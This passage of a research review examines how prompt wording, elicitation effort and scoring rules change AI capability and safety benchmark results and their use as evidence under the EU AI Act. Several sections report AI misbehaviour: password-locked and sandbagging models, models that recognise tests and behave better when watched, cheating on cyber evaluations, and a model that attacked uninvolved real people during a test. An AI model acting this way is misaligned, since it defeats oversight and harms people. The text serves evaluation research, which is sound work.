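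Refusals offer little protection if an attacker obtains the model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that further training easily removes a model's safeguards. For an attacker with the weights, the relevant comparison is therefore 38% against 61%.

Ranking real models by dangerous knowledge can also be a poor guide to how often they comply with dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) measured both in four models, all now old, using chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55% correct) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) complied about as rarely as o1.

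### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define the target of capability elicitation as the score a model could reach with about as much extra effort as a motivated bad actor would make, through prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) or more computation per task. They cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who used tools, chain-of-thought and other techniques to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. If a developer releases a model after a weak test and somebody then discovers such a technique, the model is already in use without enough protection.

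Shah and colleagues see no clear point at which an evaluator should stop trying to improve a score, because there will always be some further way to improve it. They consider a rule that the evaluator should put in more effort than an attacker would, allowing for the quality of the work, but they think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of safety researchers' time, and they leave the question open.

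Developers' stated policies don't establish whether safety testers try as hard as an attacker would, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework half marks on this point. The developer promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating a model, but doesn't explain why that effort would match an attacker's.

Publishing the score at several prompt-search budgets helps show whether the search stopped too early. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound and can't show that the model lacks the ability. The budget for the model's own work matters as much as the budget for finding prompts. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computation changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared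 to be improving.

A score that has stopped rising is better evidence, but still not proof, because prompting may be unable to bring out the ability at all. *The Elicitation Game* tested this on models deliberately trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of models locked with a new, more robust method. They recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it.

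These models are an extreme case, since ordinary training doesn't include a password and a real model may have no ability hidden so well. But the experiment shows that a thorough prompt search can miss an ability that a model has. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Testing them only with prompts doesn't show what attackers could get from them by fine-tuning.

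Strong elicitation can also make a score too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a prompt search could select wording that encourages cheating. An evaluator should therefore check what the model did on the tasks it solved only with the tuned prompt.

### The government test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a recent comparison in which these choices mattered. CAISI is the American government's centre for testing AI, and Kimi K3 is a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, with plans to publish its weights later that month. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

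| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 (average) |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to reduce refusals and measure their full capability. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Treating the models differently was right for this test because the aim was to keep refusals out of every model's capability score. It would be wrong for comparing what the public can do with each model, since the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

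Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens. The published assessment doesn't describe the prompts or the agent software, so readers can't tell whether they suited Kimi K3 as well as they suited the American models. This could matter because changing the software around a model more than doubled one of its scores in HarnessOpt-Bench. The assessment also reports no results for a fine-tuned Kimi K3, although anyone with the weights can fine-tune it.

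Still, the main conclusion probably holds. The gap on the hardest outcome, 0 versus 20, is very large, and the network attack results support the same conclusion. The count of complete attacks is weaker evidence, because the difference between one success in ten attempts and six in ten is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The institutes call the results preliminary and note that they could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3. For a threat assessment, the single success may matter more than the averages, since an attacker can try again. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attack.

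### Safety scores with and without answer options

For tests of behaviour, the most detailed recent evidence on the prompt's effect comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first released in March and revised in October. One of its experiments put the same 220 items to five models in two formats. In the multiple-choice format the model saw the possible answers and picked one, and in the open-ended format it saw only the question. These are the average percentages of safe or correct answers:

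| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Without the multiple-choice options, the models looked safer on all three safety tests and less knowledgeable on MMLU. They looked less sycophantic plausibly because they had to produce the flattering answer themselves rather than choose it from a list.

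However, the scorer changed along with the format. A program extracted the letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a judging model marked the open-ended ones, so the differences of about 5 to 20 points combine the effects of format and scorer. Gringras had a language model check 30 of the open-ended BBQ verdicts and found none that were too lenient. This is somewhat reassuring, but no person re-marked the open-ended sycophancy answers, where the difference was largest. A better experiment would have the same judge mark both formats.

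The effect also varied between models, and on sycophancy it changed the leader:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. Two of the ten model pairs change order between formats, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. Each model answered only 70 different sycophancy items, so each lead is about two standard errors. Opus also helped to build the evaluation software, which Gringras discloses as a conflict of interest. The open-ended result is more relevant to an assistant that people talk to in their own words.

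An agent can also change a question's format by accident. The main experiment covered six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 responses, and compared direct questions with three kinds of agent software. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to separate calls of the model. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, partly because it usually dropped the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of 200 items, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama regained nothing. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, changes that an average over models would have hidden.

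### Repeated, reworded and ambiguous answers

Most safety benchmarks put each harmful request to a model once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 such requests to four small open models 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is). A judging model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label.

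Some of this variation comes from the judge. Labels changed for 5–12% of requests even at temperature zero, where a model should repeat itself almost exactly, and Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 changes to the judge alone. Changes were far more common in unclear cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, labels were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

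This instability matters much less for a ranking than for a claim that a model will refuse a particular request. Over 876 requests, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard error of a refusal rate near 80% is only about 1.4 points. But if a model complies with a particular request one time in 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time, while a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A safety test should therefore repeat the most serious requests many times and report the worst result as well as the average.

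Rewording gives less consistent results. UK AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic models are. In a small informal experiment, 14 models were then given up to 26 rewordings of each prompt in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's scores more than repeating the same prompt did, and presenting the question as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic. The other results were mostly noise. More capable models weren't generally steadier, and deeper changes of wording didn't have larger effects than typing errors and other surface changes. The experiment had only seven original prompts, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The results don't support the idea that an evaluator can predict which rewordings will be unfavourable, so the evaluator has to try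 them.

Rankings can also change when the prompts and responses stay the same. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran five safety benchmarks on 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. On most of these benchmarks, a harmful response scores 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. A model that produces only gibberish can therefore score 0.5, the same as one that refuses half of the harmful requests and fully answers the rest.

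On the HarmBench benchmark, the judge marked 55% of responses from 16 models as ambiguous, and the scoring rule gave each of these half a mark. Shaik and colleagues tried other ways of counting them, such as treating them all as safe or all as harmful, or leaving them out. A typical model's rank varied by 7.4 places out of 16 depending on the method. On a set of short and obviously unsafe requests, only 6% of responses were ambiguous and ranks varied by less than one place. Larger models give far fewer ambiguous answers, so their rankings should be steadier. But the scoring rule would be a bad target for a prompt search with a model of any size, because a prompt could gain half a mark for every harmful answer it made vague.

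### Defensive system prompts

The simplest defence is to add an instruction to the system prompt, though Shah and colleagues write that training a model to refuse works better in practice. Another informal experiment suggests that the difference can be small. It compared two related reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, only one of which had special safety training. Without a system prompt, the safety-trained model refused far more harmful requests. With a suitable system prompt, the other model came within 5% of its refusal rate and wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests on a difficult set. A list of principles and a list of detailed rules worked about equally well. The two models were built on different base models and the experiment had only three runs, so it isn't a clean test of training against prompting, but it shows how much a ranking on refusals can depend on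 whether the models have a system prompt.

Every such test should include harmless requests, because otherwise a prompt that makes a model refuse everything would get a perfect score. A defensive instruction can also do less obvious damage. In another experiment, Gringras gave six models 300 questions about social bias and told them, with increasing insistence, to review their answers for bias. The mildest instruction changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The strongest lowered it for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, as models became more likely to reply "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. The gap between these two models, the best and worst of the six, grew from 7.6 to 27.3 points.

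The evaluator should test every candidate both with and without the defensive prompt, to separate the prompt's effect from the model's. The attacks used for scoring must differ from those used for tuning. Even then, a fixed list of attacks probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker will adapt to it. To compensate, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and keeping the testers separate from the team that built the defences.

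### Models that recognise a test

All of these behaviour scores rely on a model acting in a test as it would in use. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Apollo Research which found that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. Some models also reason about how to respond strategically. They may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than they otherwise would on a safety test. Both make the model look safer than it is. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

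The wording of a prompt can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In the SAP experiment, the optimised prompt for database queries included a warning about "a lower evaluation score", which no customer would write. A prompt search might select such phrases if they make a model behave better. This does little harm to a capability score unless the model responds by sandbagging, but in a safety test it could produce good behaviour that disappears when the phrase is removed.

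Prompt wording is only one of the clues that a model is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent it had placed in a sealed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, and a more natural prompt wouldn't have hidden the test from it.

Evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it has recognised a test, but this reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models. So if a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

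In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

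Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The scores can't show which is right, because either could produce the same improvement.

An evaluator can measure how much the wording affects a safety score by running each scenario twice with the same tools and scorer, once worded like an exam and once like a real user's message. If the model behaves better in the exam version, the safety score should come from the user version. If it behaves the same in both, it may not change its behaviour when tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

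## Using benchmark scores as evidence of compliance

Before a regulator, an auditor or a bank's risk department can act on a benchmark score, somebody has to turn it into a verdict, such as "this model is safe enough to release" or "this product meets a legal requirement". The choice of prompt can change that verdict, and the people who rely on it often can't find out which prompts the evaluator used.

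### What the European rules require

The NAAIMES and NIST guidance on good practice is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, with separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

The strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show compliance another way. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding access to a model or recalling it, were due to start a year later. Older models have until August 2027 to comply.

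High-risk systems include software that scores loan applicants or screens job candidates. The provider must draw up technical documentation and assess the system's compliance before putting it on the market. A finished system includes its prompt, so the natural test uses the prompt that the provider ships. A general-purpose model has no single prompt, so the Code has to deal with a wide range of possible uses and misuses.

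The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Its third appendix requires full evaluations to have three qualities, and the glossary gives examples of how a developer may show each of them:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer may show it with large samples, statistical tests, separate training and test data, or repeated runs that vary parts of the test, including "the strength of prompts".
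- For external validity, a developer may document how the test environment differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results under the same conditions. A developer may give its data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models.

The appendix also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, and it lists prompt engineering among the methods. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, which calls for optimised prompts, and the model's expected context of use, which calls for deployment prompts. A developer that reports only a default-prompt score has probably met neither requirement. Evaluators should also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

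The standards are demanding, but they leave developers a lot of discretion. The appendix sets no minimum number of prompts and no search budget. The glossary lists forms of evidence only as examples and doesn't define the strength of a prompt. The lighter tests that developers run throughout a model's life don't have to meet the appendix's standards.

Comparisons between models also have legal weight under the Code. A developer can skip independent external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that qualifies as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. Suppose the new model scores 58% and the reference model 62% with a default prompt, but the new model scores 71% and the reference model 66% with optimised prompts. The new model meets this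 condition on the default scores but fails it on the optimised ones, which would rule out the exemption.

The benchmark runs for this comparison have to follow the Code's rules for evaluations, so the scores from optimised prompts should determine the result. The Code also calls for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error. But neither of the relevant appendices requires developers to search equally hard for each model's best prompt. A developer that searched hard for the reference model's best prompt but made little effort with the new model would make the new model look safer than it is.

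### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a rule requires 80% accuracy, and a model scores 77% on a 150-item test with the default prompt and 84% with an optimised one. Neither score establishes whether the model meets the requirement, because with 150 items both 95% confidence intervals include 80%. The interval is about 70% to 84% for the default prompt and 78% to 90% for the optimised one.

The verdict therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

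| Rule for passing | Default prompt (77%) | Optimised prompt (84%) |
|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 80% | Fail | Pass |
| The whole interval is at or above 80% | Fail | Fail |
| Some of the interval is at or above 80% | Pass | Pass |

A pass mark is incomplete without such a rule. The second rule requires the provider to prove that its model is good enough, which seems right if errors could injure someone. The third requires the regulator to prove that the model falls short, which may be right before it imposes a fine.

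Testing more items would reduce the uncertainty but would not settle whether the model complies. With 1,000 items and the same two scores, the intervals would run from about 74% to just under 80% and from 82% to 86%, so the model would clearly fail with one prompt and clearly pass with the other. Both results would be correct, and which one counts depends on what the rule is about. The 84% score applies to a product like the delivery-note reader, which ships with its prompt, while the 77% score is probably more relevant to a public chatbot.

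The pass mark also depends on how models were prompted when it was set. Suppose the regulator chose 80% because acceptable models had scored about that much with default prompts. In the experiment by Aali and colleagues, the best of five prompts raised scores by about 6 points on average. If providers could submit their best score from several prompts, models well below the intended standard would pass.

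On a test of dangerous capability, the provider has an incentive to report a low score instead of a high one. If a score of 80% meant that a model needed stronger safeguards, the provider would avoid them by reporting the 77% and not looking for a better prompt. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of an unexplained prompt search when the provider benefits from a high score, and of the lack of a search when the provider benefits from a low score.

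### Tools that map benchmarks to legal requirements

Software can already produce results that look like a compliance verdict. COMPL-AI, by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates principles behind the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public benchmarks. The other six, including explainability, have no benchmark score. Its developers state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. The test suite is open source, so an assessor with some technical skill should be able to look up its prompts.

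*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for staff who approve products but usually don't read code. The bank BNP Paribas uses the tool, though none of the published test runs fed into a decision to release a product. The tool runs benchmarks for COMPL-AI's 12 measurable requirements, scores each requirement from 0 to 1 and assigns it to one of three bands, divided at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues describe these boundaries as policy choices that don't come from the Act. The dashboard also shows the Trust Factor, a weighted average of four requirements, on a gauge from 0 to 100.

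These are the results for four small open models. The last row is recalculated from the others:

| Requirement (weight) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience (0.35) | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity (0.25) | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy (0.20) | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness (0.20) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
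| Trust Factor | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Trust Factor without privacy and robustness | 53.1 | 40.6 | 53.1 | 54.0 |

The privacy and robustness scores are the same for every model because neither score measured the model. The privacy test scanned a set of invented bank documents. The proper robustness test uses altered MMLU questions, but it couldn't run on this setup, and every model got full marks on a simpler substitute. These two scores contribute about 35 points to each Trust Factor. Without them, all four models stay in the middle band, though Qwen2.5 is only just inside it.

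Robustness is also the requirement closest to prompt sensitivity, so the perfect scores could easily mislead a reviewer who wanted to know whether wording matters. VERA marks the substitute in its detailed table but not on the gauge. Its developers added the mark after a reviewer at the bank mistook a substitute score for a real one.

VERA records the code version and individual responses for each run, which is more than most published results offer. But Quériaux and colleagues don't report the wording of the prompts or test any alternatives. This matters more because each benchmark is scored only as a pass or a fail. A capability score of 0.8 means that four of five benchmarks passed. If a different prompt pushed one of the four below its threshold, the score would fall to 0.6 and the requirement would drop from the top band to the middle one. Each benchmark run used up to 150 items, as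 in the pass-mark example, so chance alone could also push a benchmark near its threshold below it.

In a study with ten participants, nine of them AI researchers, the dashboard raised the share of correct answers about a set of results from 45% to 70%. The biggest improvement was in counting how many requirements fell in each band, which one participant managed with the raw files and nine with the dashboard. The number who could find a model response rose only from five to six. This is a drawback, because reading responses is the easiest way to notice that a prompt has caused a low score. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the overall gain.

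### Risks that general benchmarks don't cover

A better prompt can't help if the benchmark has no questions about the risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well six well-known benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. A language model labelled all 194,955 questions, after a test on 597 that experts had labelled by hand. The researchers then grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks:

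| Systemic risk | Related questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate the coverage. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber abilities, and most of the others in that row tested whether a model tends to encourage lawbreaking. Only 17 questions were about the weapons themselves. Most of the questions under loss of control came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

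The figure for manipulation is high mostly because of the labelling. It includes over 100,000 questions that supposedly test for hallucination, which means stating false information as fact. Most of these are from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as hallucination. The total of 115,700 MMLU questions is about eight times the size of the benchmark's test set, so it evidently includes the training questions too. The model also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which looks wrong. Experts had checked only 30 questions from that benchmark.

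Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance. This is clearly right for the six they studied. However, they left out coding tests, and their sample has no specialised test of dangerous capability like the ExploitBench set that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3. The study therefore shows that a high score on MMLU can't replace a good test for these risks, but it doesn't show that such tests are missing.

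### Language models as compliance assessors

Language models can also assess compliance. Checking one AI system against the Act is estimated to take up to two and a half days of work or cost about €7,500, so it is tempting to have a model read the provider's documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 extracts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The extracts cover eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and five articles of the Act. The instructions steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards a specific breach. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, then read each extract and rated the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The middle rating served as the reference answer.

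The experts agreed only moderately (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In the most extreme case, one credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one consistently strict and the other lenient.

Ten models then rated the same extracts. The main measure was a weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (0.863), followed by GPT-5 (0.849) and Grok 4 (0.829), and o3 mini scored lowest (0.624). These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the extracts and a lower one on only 2%, so a regulator who relied on it would miss many breaches.

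Every model received the same instructions, including one to be "rigorous but fair". Marino and colleagues tried other prompts only on GPT-4o. The ranks in this table assume that the other nine models kept their original scores:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Kappa | Average rating compared with experts | Rank of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ("rigorous but fair") | 0.775 | +0.46 | 4th |
| No instruction about tone | 0.759 | +0.49 | 5th |
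| "Harsh but fair" | 0.722 | +0.13 | 8th |
| Standard, without the text of the law | 0.654 | +0.58 | 9th |

Changing the prompt's tone was enough to move GPT-4o down four places. The harsh prompt corrected most of its leniency but made its ratings follow the experts' order less closely. The same prompt might have made the errors larger for models that were already stricter than the experts, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody tested the other nine models with a second prompt, so the ranking holds only for the standard one. Even with that prompt, some places would probably change on new extracts, because the fourth and fifth models differ by just 0.003.

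These results support using a good model to find passages that a lawyer should check, but they give much weaker support for letting a model decide whether a system complies. The extracts are fictional, and real assessments involve long exchanges with the provider's staff. Marino and colleagues also warn that providers could adapt their documentation to the assessor. A prompt optimiser could automate this by rewriting the documentation to raise the assessor's rating, just as it rewrites a prompt to raise a score. The rating would then rise without any change to the system itself.

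### How much evaluators disclose

An assessor needs to know the prompt to check its effect. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 language-model studies in leading medical journals. Of these studies, 97% named the model's version, but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 15% addressed the randomness of the responses.

Gringras and Salahshoor ran their own, much larger audit of 18,574 papers from medicine, law, coding, education and other fields, using a language model to extract the details. Of the papers available in full, 18% gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. This omission is serious because the reasoning setting can matter much more than the wording, as with the law-school questions. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from results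 on particular models.

Published benchmark results are no better documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most records gave neither the temperature nor the maximum response length. The prompt wasn't one of the required settings, so the 96.5% figure doesn't show how often prompts were missing. The figure may also overstate the problem, because some of the data came from leaderboards, and the original reports may contain details missing from the records.

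For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% of them. Independent checks were also rare, as 98% of all pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Published scores for GPT-5 on a set of 500 mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, so whether it met a pass mark of 90% would depend on which score the provider cited.

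Developers' safety frameworks have a similar gap. The framework that got half marks for its elicitation is an example. The Code should help, since developers who follow it must add safety margins that allow for under-elicitation. But outsiders can't judge whether a margin is wide enough unless the developer shows how the score rose with the search budget.

A regulator can find out more than the public about how a model was evaluated. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release, and to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. The public may get only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company that buys access to a model should therefore ask for its contract to include the details the summary leaves out.

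### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor doesn't need to repeat a provider's tests to find most of these problems. The following evidence would expose them:

- The full prompts, including the system prompt and exemplars, with the model version, date, reasoning setting and response limit. If any of these is missing, nobody can tell why two organisations got 84.7% and 98.9% on the same test.
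- A dated record, from before the test, of how the provider would choose the prompt. This stops a provider from trying several prompts and then presenting the most convenient one as its standard.
- Scores with a default prompt or a standardised set as well as with the optimised prompt. A model that passes with only one wording may fail for customers who write their own.
- The search budget, the number of searches, and the score at several budgets. For dangerous capabilities, this shows whether the developer stopped looking while the score was still rising.
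- Proof that the tuning and evaluation items were separate. Otherwise the score of the winning prompt includes the luck that made it win.
- The confidence interval, and a rule for what happens when it includes the pass mark. In the example with 150 items, a provider could otherwise present 84% as a clear pass.
- A random sample of responses marked wrong, and a count of unreadable ones. This catches scorers that reject correct answers, as in the problem about Tom's trees.
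- A table that links each legal requirement to its tests and marks every substitute, written declaration and gap. It would have shown that VERA's perfect robustness scores came from a stand-in, and it prevents a high MMLU score from passing as evidence about cyberattacks.
- For a finished product, a test with the prompt that customers will actually use, repeated whenever the provider changes the prompt or the model. An old result may describe a system that no longer exists.
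- If a language model helped with the assessment, its instructions, its ratings under at least one other set of instructions, and a lawyer's review of a sample that includes documents it approved. A lenient assessor makes most of its mistakes on those, and a review of only the rejected documents would miss them.
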